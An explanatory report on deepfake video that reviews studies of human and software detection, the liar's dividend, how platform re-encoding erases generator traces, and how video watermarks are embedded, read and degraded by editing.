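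How often a viewer's suspicions are right also depends on the share of clips that are fake. Half the clips in these tests were fake, far more than most people meet in a day. If 50 of the 1,000 clips in someone's feed were synthetic, and that person were as accurate as Xue and colleagues' average participant, they would correctly suspect about 31 of the fakes but also suspect about 347 of the 950 real clips, so about eleven in twelve of their suspicions would be wrong. People probably suspect far fewer real clips when nobody has asked them to look for fakes, but then they miss more fakes too.

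Live conversation may be easier to judge than a short clip. According to *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5 per cent of people who talked to an AI avatar on screen said they had realised what it was within 10 seconds, and only 1 per cent said they never did. These figures rely on participants' recollections. An AI model also chose the avatars' words, so participants could notice odd conversation as well as an odd face. In the Hong Kong romance fraud, a person chose the words, so victims did not have that clue.

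### Whether video persuades more than text

Believing that an event happened is different from changing one's opinion because of it. David Rand, who worked on the best-known experiments about this, gave MIT News the example of an advert for stain remover. A viewer may believe that the stain vanished and still not want to buy the product.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans. In the first, for each of several adverts from a set of 48 political ones, people watched the advert, read its transcript or received nothing. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19 in the same way. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* reports that people were modestly more likely to believe that events had happened if they watched the video than if they read the transcript. Video's advantage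 over text was only a third as large for attitudes and intended behaviour. The results hardly varied with age, party or political knowledge.

These were genuine videos, many of them adverts that viewers expected to be one-sided. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested fabricated ones in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They worked with a professional actor and technology companies to create deepfakes of a political scandal involving Senator Elizabeth Warren, then presented the same falsehoods to other participants as text or audio. They found that the format made little difference. According to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a blog article about the research, the share deceived was 42 per cent for video, 44 per cent for audio and 42 per cent for text. The fakes also made people think worse of their target, but WashU's *Political deepfake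 videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes this effect as similar to that of other fake news and negative campaign adverts.

Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) write in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* that political deepfakes may be no more persuasive or credible than written disinformation, and that evidence is still scarce. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports that people are better at telling real political speeches from invented ones on video than in a transcript. A video lets viewers judge the speaker's face, voice and manner of speaking as well as the words.

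All of these experiments asked people to take in the message, which removes one of video's main advantages. Rand suggested that video may catch more attention in a feed than text does. If ten times as many people watch a video as read the text, the video can change more minds in total even if it is no more convincing to each person. The experiments also measured small shifts in opinion about politicians, whom many people already like or dislike. A fake investment advert can succeed if only a few people out of millions click a link, and an experiment with a few thousand participants is too small to detect such rare responses.

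### Telling viewers that a clip is fake

A correction will only partly work if people forget that a video is fake or dislike its target anyway. Hashmi and colleagues' experiment is a useful test of memory. After each judgement, they told participants whether the video was real or fake, then showed them the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on one collection and 8.6 on the other, but reached only about 68 per cent on both, even though participants had already been told every answer.

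The gain came mostly from recognising more fakes, and participants mistook real videos for fakes as often as before. They also changed their minds about 28 per cent of the videos in one collection and 33 per cent in the other, sometimes from a right answer to a wrong one. Remembering which of 40 similar clips were fake is harder than remembering one striking story about a minister. But people see many more than 40 clips in a week, and they rarely learn which are fake.

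Labels may reduce sharing, though. Xue and colleagues cite research that found people consistently value content less when it has an AI label, which fits their own finding that people who are very sure a clip is AI are less willing to share it. Neither finding shows that a label would undo a change in viewers' opinion of the person in the video.

Some people who want fake videos expect them to harm the target even when viewers know they are fake. Rini describes a user's request on a Reddit forum for deepfakes, which came to light in January 2018. The user wanted a sexual video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, and wrote, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done." Nobody seems to have made the video. To test this idea, an experimenter could show some people a scandalous deepfake clearly labeled as fake and others nothing, then compare their opinions of the target.

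### Dismissing genuine footage

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing real footage as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured this benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read a report, and in two of the experiments others watched the video.

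Participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. Another blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to resist them. The researchers measured whether participants would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

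Against written reports, both statements raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that also used video. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent with no response to between 32 and 34 per cent. Support rose among members of the politician's own party, independents and, to a smaller extent, members of the other party. A false claim of misinformation also raised support more than an apology did.

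The lie mostly failed against video. In February 2021 neither statement had a significant effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the appeal to supporters raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the appeal to uncertainty still had no significant effect. The researchers suggest several explanations for the change. The repeat took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and it drew its participants from a different survey company. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 per cent in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2022.

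The difference between text and video may be partly due to wording. In the text version the politician only denied the story, while in the video version the politician had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bigger accusation. That claim was also less plausible in 2022 than it is now, when nearly anyone can produce a convincing video of a politician. The experiments are therefore good evidence that such denials used to work poorly against video, but weak evidence that they still do.

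The liar's dividend may not depend much on AI even in the written cases. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a story misinformation was at least as effective as a plain denial, but a plain denial can be plausible without deepfakes. They had also expected a loss of trust in the media, which is part of what Rini fears, but found none. This does not settle the argument, because a single false denial in a survey could hardly produce the gradual loss of trust that Rini describes.

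Doubt about genuine footage has already contributed to a failed coup attempt in Gabon. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents claimed that the video was machine-generated and that he was dead. Bongo later reappeared, and Rini judges it unlikely that the video was a deepfake. The false claim harmed the person filmed, unlike a liar's dividend, which protects that person. The case shows that people can reject a real recording for political reasons before convincing fakes are common.

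According to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, lawyers have raised the same doubt in court. Prosecutors charged Guy Reffitt with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the attack of 6 January 2021, and his lawyer argued that the evidence might be AI-generated. The article also cites a March 2026 New York Times report about a "proof of life" video that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, posted amid doubts caused by AI.

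### Video and still images compared

The persuasion and denial experiments compare video with text or audio, not with photographs. They show that video was more believable than a written account and harder to deny, but a photograph might have had similar advantages. Politicians do try to deny photographs, as Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, did in 2017 when he dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

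People seem to recognise fake images and fake videos only slightly better than chance, according to Xue and colleagues' summary of earlier research. Movement in a video gives viewers more clues, such as one stick turning into two, but a clue may last only a moment, whereas viewers can study a photograph for as long as they like.

Rini gives four reasons for thinking that deepfakes threaten trust more than retouched photographs did: video feels more like real experience, a forger can quickly produce a new recording to answer a challenge, machines can flood public debate with conflicting recordings, and people use video to check photographs. The first reason fits Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that video is more believable than text. Speed and volume no longer distinguish video from photographs, because image generators are just as fast. Rini allowed that photographs might soon face the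 same problem.

Video differs from photography most in its use for checking photographs. In 2019 a photograph seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a campaign event, and a journalist looked for video to check whether it was genuine. The video showed a slightly less strange scene. This check worked because a forger could not easily make a video to match an altered photograph. Generators can now animate the photograph itself, so a forger can make a video that seems to confirm a fake. Separate recordings from different angles are still harder to fake, because every detail has to agree. In 2016 reporters used two such videos to show that Donald Trump's campaign manager had grabbed a journalist, which the campaign had denied.

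## Why detection software misses fake video

Detection software scores how suspicious each video looks, and the person running it chooses a threshold above which to call a video fake. A low threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real videos, so researchers need several numbers to describe a detector. The false-positive rate is the share of real videos it wrongly flags. The detection rate at 1 per cent false positives is the share of fakes it catches when the threshold is set to flag only one real video in a hundred. AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

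Developers often report AUCs above 0.9 for their own detectors. The scores fall sharply when other researchers test them on clips from newer generators or clips that have passed through social media. How far they fall depends on what each detector looks for.

### Four kinds of evidence

Some detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. A generator's decoder enlarges a compressed grid into full-size frames, which leaves a faint, regular pattern that viewers can't see. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) exposed this pattern by subtracting a smoothed copy of each frame, which removes the recognisable scene and leaves the fine detail. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into wave patterns and gives the strength of each. The generated clips, unlike the real videos, had peaks at particular wave patterns, both within frames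 and from one frame to the next. The team built a detector from this finding, and later researchers call it WaveRep.

Other detectors examine frames one at a time with a general-purpose image model, so they ignore movement. One such model, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures to convert any image into a list of numbers that summarises it. UFD, RINE and GenD each add a small program trained to sort these lists into real and generated.

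Motion detectors, such as D3, compare frames. D3 converts each frame into numbers, then measures how fast the numbers change and how much that speed varies. It needs no training on fakes because it relies on a difference in how generated and filmed scenes vary.

Vision-language models take in pictures or video and answer in words. A user can ask a general model such as Google's Gemini whether a clip is real, and developers have trained other models specifically for this task, including Skyra and BusterX++. These models can give a reason, such as a cup that changes shape when someone lifts it. A journalist can check that reason by watching the clip, but can't check a bare score that way. However, the stated reason may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

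### How re-encoding removes the traces

Platforms compress a video again when a user uploads it, which engineers call re-encoding. The software that does this, a codec, works roughly as follows:

1. It cuts each frame into small blocks. For most blocks it finds a similar patch nearby, usually in a neighbouring frame, and stores only where to copy it from.
2. It subtracts the copied patch from the actual block, which leaves a faint picture of whatever the copy got wrong.
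3. It describes this leftover as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to the finest texture, and gives each pattern a strength.
4. It divides each strength by a fixed step and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 10, a strength of 43 becomes 4 and comes back as 40, but a strength of 3 becomes 0 and never comes back.
5. It smooths the joins between the rebuilt blocks, which blurs some of the texture that is left.

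When a platform compresses a video, the codec rounds the weakest patterns to zero first, and these are usually the fine ones. Viewers hardly notice, and the file becomes much smaller. A generator's trace is also weak and fine, so it disappears along with the texture of skin and grass. Some platforms shrink the picture before compressing it, which blends neighbouring pixels and removes fine patterns. If someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the next platform repeats the process with different settings on a copy that has already lost detail.

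JPEG, the most common format for photographs, discards fine detail by rounding, much as video codecs do. But a video contains dozens of pictures per second, so codecs generally compress each one more heavily.

Corvi and colleagues compared clips from one generator before and after compression. Compression removed most of the peaks within frames and all the peaks from one frame to the next. It also added strong horizontal and vertical peaks to both real and generated videos, because codecs work in square blocks. A detector that relied on peaks in those directions could easily flag a real video.

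Some diagonal peaks survived, and the researchers designed WaveRep's training around them. They split each fake training video into 16 bands of detail and replaced some of these, but never the fine diagonal ones, with the same bands from a matching real video. The program therefore had to rely on diagonal detail. It trained on clips from a single generator, and its average accuracy across 15 generators was about 12 per cent better than that of earlier detectors.

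### Results on reposted video

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested how long such traces last. They collected 10,000 videos, about 70 per cent of them fake. They made most of the fakes by giving a generator the first frame of a real video, and others by replacing a person, changing the lighting or extending a real clip. Just over half of the source footage came from YouTube videos of crime, disasters, war and similar events.

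The researchers then simulated reposting. They measured the compression settings of WeChat, WhatsApp, TikTok, RedNote, Instagram and X from real uploads, and compressed every video using a mixed sequence of these settings. Four in ten videos went through one round of compression, three in ten through five, and the rest through ten or twenty. The researchers also removed clues unrelated to the picture, for example by cutting each real video to the length of a matching fake.

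None of the 18 detectors caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Detector | What it examines | AUC | Fakes caught at its own threshold | Real videos wrongly flagged at its own threshold | Fakes caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | pixel traces | 0.638 | 11.9% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| FIRE | pixel traces | 0.545 | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
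| GenD | single frames | 0.570 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| D3 | motion | 0.693 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 1.3% |
| Skyra-RL | vision-language model | 0.600 | 27.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| Ivy-xDetector | vision-language model | 0.649 | 13.8% | 5.4% | 3.0% |

D3 had the best AUC of all 18 detectors, but when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of real videos, it caught barely more fakes than random guessing would. It tends to score fakes slightly higher than real videos, but about the same share of real videos as of fakes gets its highest scores. FIRE caught every fake only because it flagged every video in the collection, which shows that a catch rate means nothing by itself.

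To separate the causes of failure, Liu and colleagues tested the best detector of each kind on an older collection of clips, on their own new videos, and on the same videos after 5 to 30 rounds of simulated reposting. WaveRep's AUC was 0.98 on the older clips and 0.93 on the new videos, then fell to near 0.5 within five rounds of reposting. Skyra-RL's AUC fell from 0.74 on the older clips to 0.63 on the new videos, and reposting lowered it by only another 0.06. D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout. WaveRep therefore fails mainly because of compression, while Skyra-RL is hurt more by new generators and unfamiliar scenes.

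WaveRep's 14.1 per cent probably came almost entirely from the videos with one round of compression. If it did no better than chance on the other 60 per cent, it must have caught about a third of the fakes that had been compressed once. That is still poor, but much better than the average. Platforms are therefore better placed to use the detector, because they can examine the file a user uploads before compressing it. Fact-checkers usually have only the compressed copy, often after several reposts.

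Other detectors published in November 2026 work well after one round of compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC above 0.92 even at the strongest compression tested. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes a detector that estimates the motion between frames, shifts one frame to match and measures the remaining mismatch. Strong compression lowered its AUC only from 0.855 to 0.842. But in a small trial of 32 video pairs, reducing the frame rate from 30 to 10 frames a second lowered the motion score on its own from 0.84 to chance. Neither compression test included the repeated reposting that defeated WaveRep.

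Liu and colleagues also included real clips with common phone-camera faults, such as repeated refocusing, fast-moving objects that look bent, and graininess in the dark. D3 wrongly flagged these clips as fake 39 percentage points more often than ordinary real videos. An eyewitness filming an explosion at night is likely to produce this kind of footage.

The vision-language models had the opposite weakness, and it showed up in the scenes where fabricated news does most harm. Ivy-xDetector's catch rate was about two-thirds lower on fakes showing war, crime, accidents or surveillance footage than on other fakes, and Skyra-RL's was 12.6 percentage points lower. Liu and colleagues think this is because genuine footage of such events is also chaotic and of low quality, so a model that judges by content detects nothing odd.

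### What an alarm is worth

Detection software's alarms, like viewers' suspicions, are less often right when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 10,000 are fake. At its detection rate of 14.1 per cent, WaveRep would catch 1,410 fakes and miss 8,590. It would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the 990,000 real videos, or 9,900. Only about one in eight of the 11,310 flagged videos would be fake.

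Catching more fakes would not fix this on its own. A detector that caught all 10,000 fakes at the same false-positive rate would still flag 9,900 real videos, so about half of the videos it flagged would be real. For half of WaveRep's flags to be correct without catching any more fakes, its developers would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.14 per cent. Meta wanted 95 per cent certainty before banning a suspected scam advertiser, but only one in eight of WaveRep's flags is correct.

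The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker, who examines only clips that already look doubtful. If half of those clips are fake, 93 per cent of the ones it flags will be fake, but so will 46 per cent of the rest. A newsroom could therefore reasonably treat a flag as evidence that a clip is fake, but it should not publish a clip just because the software did not flag it.

The same arithmetic applies to photographs. Video is harder to screen only if detectors catch fewer fake videos at the same false-positive rate, or if fakes make up a smaller share of video uploads.

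### New generators and misleading shortcuts

Detectors fail for reasons other than reposting. Liang and colleagues built *RA-Bench*, a collection of 17,886 videos, from real crisis footage and AI continuations. They compressed every clip with the same codec so that detectors could not sort them by file format. They then tested seven conventional detectors, which give a score but no reasons. In earlier tests on public collections, these detectors had AUCs between 0.676 and 0.986. On *RA-Bench*, their average AUC was between 0.439 and 0.573, depending on the generator.

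An AUC below 0.5 means a detector usually scored the fakes as less suspicious than the real footage. This happened in 26 of the 63 pairings of detector and generator. In principle, a user could reverse such a detector's verdicts, but only if they knew which generator had made the clip. D3's AUC averaged 0.538 on clips from open-weight generators and 0.351 on clips from commercial services. *Reality Perception Gap* relied mainly on open-weight generators, so its results may overstate D3's performance.

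General vision-language models did only a little better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten that Liang and colleagues tried, was right 63.4 per cent of the time, with real and fake videos weighted equally. Its score ranged from 74.5 per cent on clips from an LTX model to 54.3 per cent on clips from Seedance 2.0. GPT-5.5 called almost everything real and caught at most 4.4 per cent of the fakes. On the same clips, Alibaba's smallest Qwen3.5 model caught 19.7 per cent of the fakes when asked for a plain verdict and 97.8 per cent when asked for a structured diagnosis. Newer general models have come out since this test, but a newsroom would find it hard to trust a detector whose answers depend so heavily on how the question is asked.

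Skyra at first seemed to be an exception, since its two versions were right 68.5 and 69.5 per cent of the time. Its input includes a time label for each frame it examines. Liang and colleagues noticed that Skyra flagged clips ending at exactly five seconds much more often than others. When they had one generator make clips of about five seconds, instead of matching the length of the real footage, one version's catch rate rose from 33.8 to 96.4 per cent. When they replaced the time labels with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, both versions' accuracy fell to about 54 per cent.

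Clip length was also correlated with whether a clip was fake in a public set of training clips from Skyra's developers, so the model had probably learned to treat five-second clips as fake. This shortcut would fail on a 30-second clip from a current generator and could count against a real five-second video.

*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on close-up videos with soothing sounds, such as someone slicing fruit, and found a similar shortcut. Visible watermarks raised the models' scores by about 30 points on average, which means much of their apparent skill at recognising generated video came from spotting a logo. The models flagged only 12.54 per cent of the clips from Google's Veo 3.1 as fake. They did better when they could use the sound, which photographs don't have.

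Fakes that start from more real material are harder for the specially trained models to catch. Liang and colleagues had one generator make the same scenes in three ways. Skyra and BusterX++ caught an average of 70.5 per cent of the clips when the generator worked from text alone, 42.7 per cent when it started from a real frame, and 28.3 per cent when it had both the first and last frames. The conventional detectors showed no such steady decline. Extending a genuine photograph can also mislead a reverse image search.

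Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when people share a clip. They made the same four changes to 150 of the real clips and the matching fakes: converting them between two common codecs, halving their size, cutting them to 8 frames a second, and adding a news badge. The specially trained models' average catch rate fell from 46.0 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

The codec conversion alone reduced the catch rate to 29.9 per cent. Combining it with the smaller size reduced the rate to 7.9 per cent, and combining it with the badge reduced it to 14.0 per cent. The badge doesn't change the scene, but the models evidently treated this news graphic as a sign of authenticity, as people do when an imitation broadcast deceives them.

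Most shared video runs faster than eight frames a second, so 1.4 per cent is a pessimistic figure for everyday sharing. The models also became more likely to classify any video as real. Changing the threshold, which can sometimes correct such a shift, would not have helped much here, because their accuracy with real and fake videos counted equally was 47.1 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The conventional detectors were already close to guessing, and their average AUC fell from 0.514 to 0.473.

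### How people compare

People did no better than the software on the hardest clips. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips from their collection to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. Overall accuracy was 54.7 per cent, almost exactly what someone would score by calling every clip fake. The specialists did slightly worse than the students. Both groups were worst at real videos that a generator had extended, of which the students got 39.6 per cent right and the specialists 28.8 per cent.

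Twenty-two clips are too few to say much about any one type of fake. The researchers had also cropped the edges of some clips, where generators often make visible mistakes, and changed the speed of others, which removed clues that people use.

The 20 human reviewers in *RA-Bench* did better. They correctly judged fakes to be generated 60.3 per cent of the time and wrongly judged real videos to be generated 22.8 per cent of the time. If a million uploads included 10,000 fakes, reviewers with those rates would catch 6,030 of them but also flag about 226,000 real videos, so about one flagged video in 38 would be fake. People are probably less suspicious outside a test, however.

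Five reviewers each judged the same 633 fakes to be real. Gemini's accuracy fell from about 61 to about 55 per cent on these clips, so software is a weak safeguard against the fakes that people find most convincing.

People have a clearer advantage over detection software with face swaps in ordinary footage. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) began after an American judge asked the researchers, at Northwestern University, for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. Detection software failed to recognise the fakes, in which the camera moved, his face was small and the axe sometimes hid part of it.

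The researchers then trained 95 detectors and recruited 200 people to spot fakes in two collections of clips, with half of the people assigned to each. The first collection was a standard set from YouTube, mostly of people facing the camera. For the second, volunteers filmed themselves at home on their own devices, drinking coffee or opening a cupboard, and the researchers swapped faces in copies of these recordings. Half of each collection was fake. On the standard set, people averaged 74.3 per cent accuracy and the detectors 61.0 per cent. On the home footage, people averaged 78.4 per cent and the detectors 53.7 per cent.

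When people were wrong, they had mostly taken fakes for real videos, while the detectors had mostly taken real videos for fakes. Combining their judgements therefore helped on the standard set. About six people rated each video, and their pooled verdict was right 89.0 per cent of the time. Adding the detectors' pooled verdict raised this to 94.1 per cent. On the home footage, the software did not improve accuracy, which was 92.8 per cent for people alone and 92.4 per cent for people with software.

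A court or newsroom can have six people view each clip, but a platform with a million uploads would need six million judgements. These results also come from face swaps made with publicly available tools, so they may not apply to fully generated scenes, on which the *RA-Bench* reviewers did much worse.

### Software on images and on video

*Is this real?*, a University of Florida study by Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), is often cited as evidence that software has more trouble detecting fakes in video than in still images. The researchers showed still images of 200 faces, half of them generated, to 2,203 students. The students were right 49 per cent of the time, and one of two detection programs was right 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed 70 ten-second videos of people talking to another 1,901 students, who were right 63 per cent of the time. The better of two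 programs was right 49 per cent of the time and flagged 86 per cent of the real videos as fake.

The two halves of the experiment differ in much more than movement. The images suited the detection software. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, a face generator from about 2020, and the researchers chose two image detectors that other work had shown to be good at recognising the traces of such generators. The images were also clean, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

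The software had no such advantage with the videos. These came from a 2020 collection of face swaps, and the researchers left out detectors trained on that collection so that the test material would be new to all of them. This was fair, but it meant using older programs. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues accept that their results may not show how well such models could do with more suitable training. The experiment therefore shows only that two video detectors failed on unfamiliar face swaps, not that there is a general difference between images and video.

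The program that scored 97 per cent appears to be the one Liang and colleagues tested as CNNSpot. On individual frames from *RA-Bench* videos, its average AUC was 0.473 for open-weight generators and 0.422 for commercial ones. The near-perfect score applied to one kind of generated face more than to still images in general.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* gives a fairer comparison of video and images, because both came from the same places in the same year. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake on social media or on a free checking site, and kept only material with realistic faces. Publicly available detectors for both video and images performed close to guessing. Compared with the detectors' earlier tests, the paper reports an average fall in AUC of 50 per cent for video and 45 per cent for images. However, the scores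 it lists for the three main video detectors give a fall of about 41 per cent, so the drop may not have been larger for video than for images.

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) also tested detectors on real cases, using 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes. Most detectors did markedly worse on video than on images, although the best detector from a university or government had almost the same AUC on both. Paid tools generally did better than free ones.

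| Test | What was compared | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | better of two older detectors, accuracy | 97% | 49% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | students, accuracy | 49% | 63% |
| Chandra and colleagues | best public detector, AUC | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Chandra and colleagues | best public detector after retraining on 2024 material, AUC | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Chandra and colleagues | best commercial detector, AUC | 0.90 | 0.79 |
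| Lin and colleagues | best university or government detector, AUC | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The commercial tools were clearly better on images. Public detectors were better on video, both before and after retraining, but Chandra and colleagues attribute the weak improvement on images to a shortage of training images. None of the commercial tools reached the 90 per cent accuracy that the researchers expected of a trained human analyst.

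In principle, video contains more evidence than a still image. Brian Cahill, one of the Florida researchers, said that "the videos have more cues, it's a richer context", according to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*. His colleague Natalie Ebner said in Science News's *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* that the team was still investigating what people pick up on. Software can use the extra evidence too, as WaveRep does when it averages the scores of many frames so that one odd frame in a real clip need not set off an alarm. But the frames of a clip all went through the same generator and compression, so 720 of them provide much less than 720 independent pieces of evidence.

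Anyone checking a video can examine a single frame as a photograph, but the frame will usually be of poor quality. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the average video measured 576 by 720 and the average image 1,024 by 1,024, about two and a half times as many pixels. Video frames have usually also lost more detail to compression. This difference in quality could explain much of why commercial tools perform better on images. To find out, researchers would need to generate stills and clips of the same scenes with the same model, post them through the same platforms, and compare detection rates with false positives held at 1 per cent.

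## Watermarks, origin records and labels

Detection software looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, and re-encoding destroys most of them. A watermark is a trace that the maker adds on purpose and designs to survive re-encoding, so software can check for that specific trace. An origin record is a signed statement, attached to the file, of how someone made and edited the video. Platforms can use either one to decide which posts to label as AI-generated.

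### Writing and reading a watermark

Most video watermarks hide a string of bits (0s and 1s). The string may identify the company whose model made the clip or point to an entry in a database. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested openly available watermarks in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, and those for video carried 256 or 1,024 bits.

A program can add the mark after the generator has finished. A neural network called the embedder takes a frame and the string and computes a faint pattern of pixel changes that encodes the string. The program adds this pattern to the frame and repeats the process through the clip. Developers train the embedder together with a second network, the reader, and compress, shrink or crop the marked frames during training, so the embedder learns to put the string where it will survive and the reader learns to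 recover it from damaged copies. A stronger pattern survives more damage, but viewers are more likely to notice it.

A company that controls the generator can embed a watermark while the model generates a clip. One method retrains the model's decoder so that all its output contains the watermark. Another hides a pattern in the random noise from which generation starts. A detector then runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and checks it for the pattern. Neither method can mark footage that already exists.

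The software reads a watermark by giving each bit a score in each frame, high for a probable 1 and low for a probable 0. In their video tests, Kazempourradi and colleagues averaged these scores over all the frames of a clip, rounded each average to 0 or 1, and compared the result with the expected string of bits. If enough bits match, the software reports a watermark.

### How many bits have to match

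The reader gives an answer for every bit even if a video has no mark. Its answers are then like coin tosses, and about 50 bits in 100 will match the expected string by luck. A threshold of 75 matches makes a false alarm very unlikely. The probability is

[C(100,75) + C(100,76) + … + C(100,100)] / 2^100,

where C(100,75) is the number of ways to choose 75 bits out of 100. This comes to about 0.00000028, or about 3 in 10 million.

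Kazempourradi and colleagues use the same formula and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below one in a million. For a 100-bit watermark, that threshold is 74 matching bits. A platform that checked a million unmarked uploads this way should expect less than one false alarm, whereas a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would raise about 10,000.

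The calculation assumes that the software looks for one particular string. If a service gave each of a million users a different string and compared an unmarked clip with all of them, the chance of at least one false match at the threshold of 75 would be about one in four. Tracing a clip to a user's account therefore requires a longer string or a higher threshold than showing that a company's model made it. Short strings can produce false matches even when the software looks for only one, because about one unmarked file in 65,536 would match every bit of a 16-bit mark.

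Watermark detectors can produce many more false positives when they are not given a specific string to look for. The detector for TrustMark, a family of image watermarks, reports a mark whenever the bits it reads form any valid code. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that it reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version.

### Why video gives a mark more room

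Compression and editing cause watermark-reading software to misread some bits. Suppose it misreads each bit in 30 per cent of frames. From one frame, or a photograph with the same damage, it would read about 70 of 100 bits correctly and would reach the threshold of 75 correct bits only about one time in six.

With 25 frames, about a second of video, the software can take a majority vote on each bit. The vote is wrong only if the reader misread the bit in 13 or more frames. If the errors in different frames are independent, the probability is the sum of

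C(25,i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(25−i)

for every i from 13 to 25, which is about 1.75 per cent. About 98 of the 100 bits are then correct, and the clip passes easily. A photograph can also repeat its mark in several areas, but a 30-second clip has 720 frames in which to do so.

*Gaussian Shannon* (2026) describes a limit on the vote that applies to marks in general. If the error rate is below one half, the chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially as the number of independent readings grows. At an error rate of one half, each reading is a guess, so adding more readings does not help.

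### What editing does to the vote

Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because codecs copy patches, along with any damage, from one frame to another. Some watermarking programs also reuse a pattern across frames to save computing time. *Video Seal* (2024) describes a method that computes the pattern for the first frame of a short run and copies it to the rest. The watermark reader then gets the same pattern on almost the same picture and tends to make the same mistake. If 25 frames were worth only five independent readings, the majority vote would be wrong 16 per cent of the time instead of 1.75 per cent. The clip would usually still pass, with about 84 bits correct, but by a much smaller margin.

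Cropping can damage a watermark more than compression or resizing because it shifts the picture in every frame, so the detector searches for the pattern in the wrong place. In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026), the mark survived compression, halving of the picture size and conversion from 30 to 24 frames a second almost without error, but after cropping the detector did little better than chance. The researchers then tied the pattern to fixed positions in the frame. This version survived cropping to 90 per cent in all three test clips and to 80 per cent in two of them, but it failed when the frame rate changed.

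Changing the order or number of frames in a video also defeats many watermarks designed for photographs, which have no sequence of frames. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) reports that after software averaged neighbouring frames or shuffled them slightly, 50 to 70 per cent of the bits in such marks were read correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Trimming does less damage if every frame carries the whole watermark string, since a two-second excerpt still has about 48 frames. Generated material inserted into real footage is harder to detect. Four generated seconds in a three-minute news report make up about 2 per cent of its frames, so averaging over the whole report would hide the mark. The software can check each four-second stretch separately, but testing 45 stretches raises the false alarm rate from about 0.3 to 13 in a million. That rate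 is still very low, so the main drawback is the extra computing time.

### How well marks survive in tests

*Pixel Seal* (2025) reports results for one of the strongest open video watermarks. The detector read every bit correctly on untouched clips, 98 per cent of bits after geometric changes such as cropping, 86 per cent after compression and 68 per cent after a combination of edits. To limit false positives to one in a million, about 65 per cent of the bits in a 256-bit mark must match. The average clip would therefore only just pass after the combined edits, and somewhat worse ones would fail.

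Kazempourradi and colleagues also found that Pixel Seal gave the best balance of quality, robustness and computing requirements for images and video. On the same altered copies, checking for an expected watermark identified more of the videos than matching them against a database of fingerprints. The watermark tests used only six 2.5-second clips, so they give no firm ranking for video. Some readings also changed with the type of processor, because different computers convert colours slightly differently, so a verdict close to the threshold could depend on which machine produced it.

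Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes testing watermarks on still images against 30 common changes, with the detectors set to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. A platform receiving a million unmarked uploads would get about 1,000 false alarms at that setting, so it would want a stricter one. Tests of video watermarks have broadened too. *SPDMark* (2025) covers added subtitles, two rounds of compression, simulated filming of a screen and the loss of half the frames.

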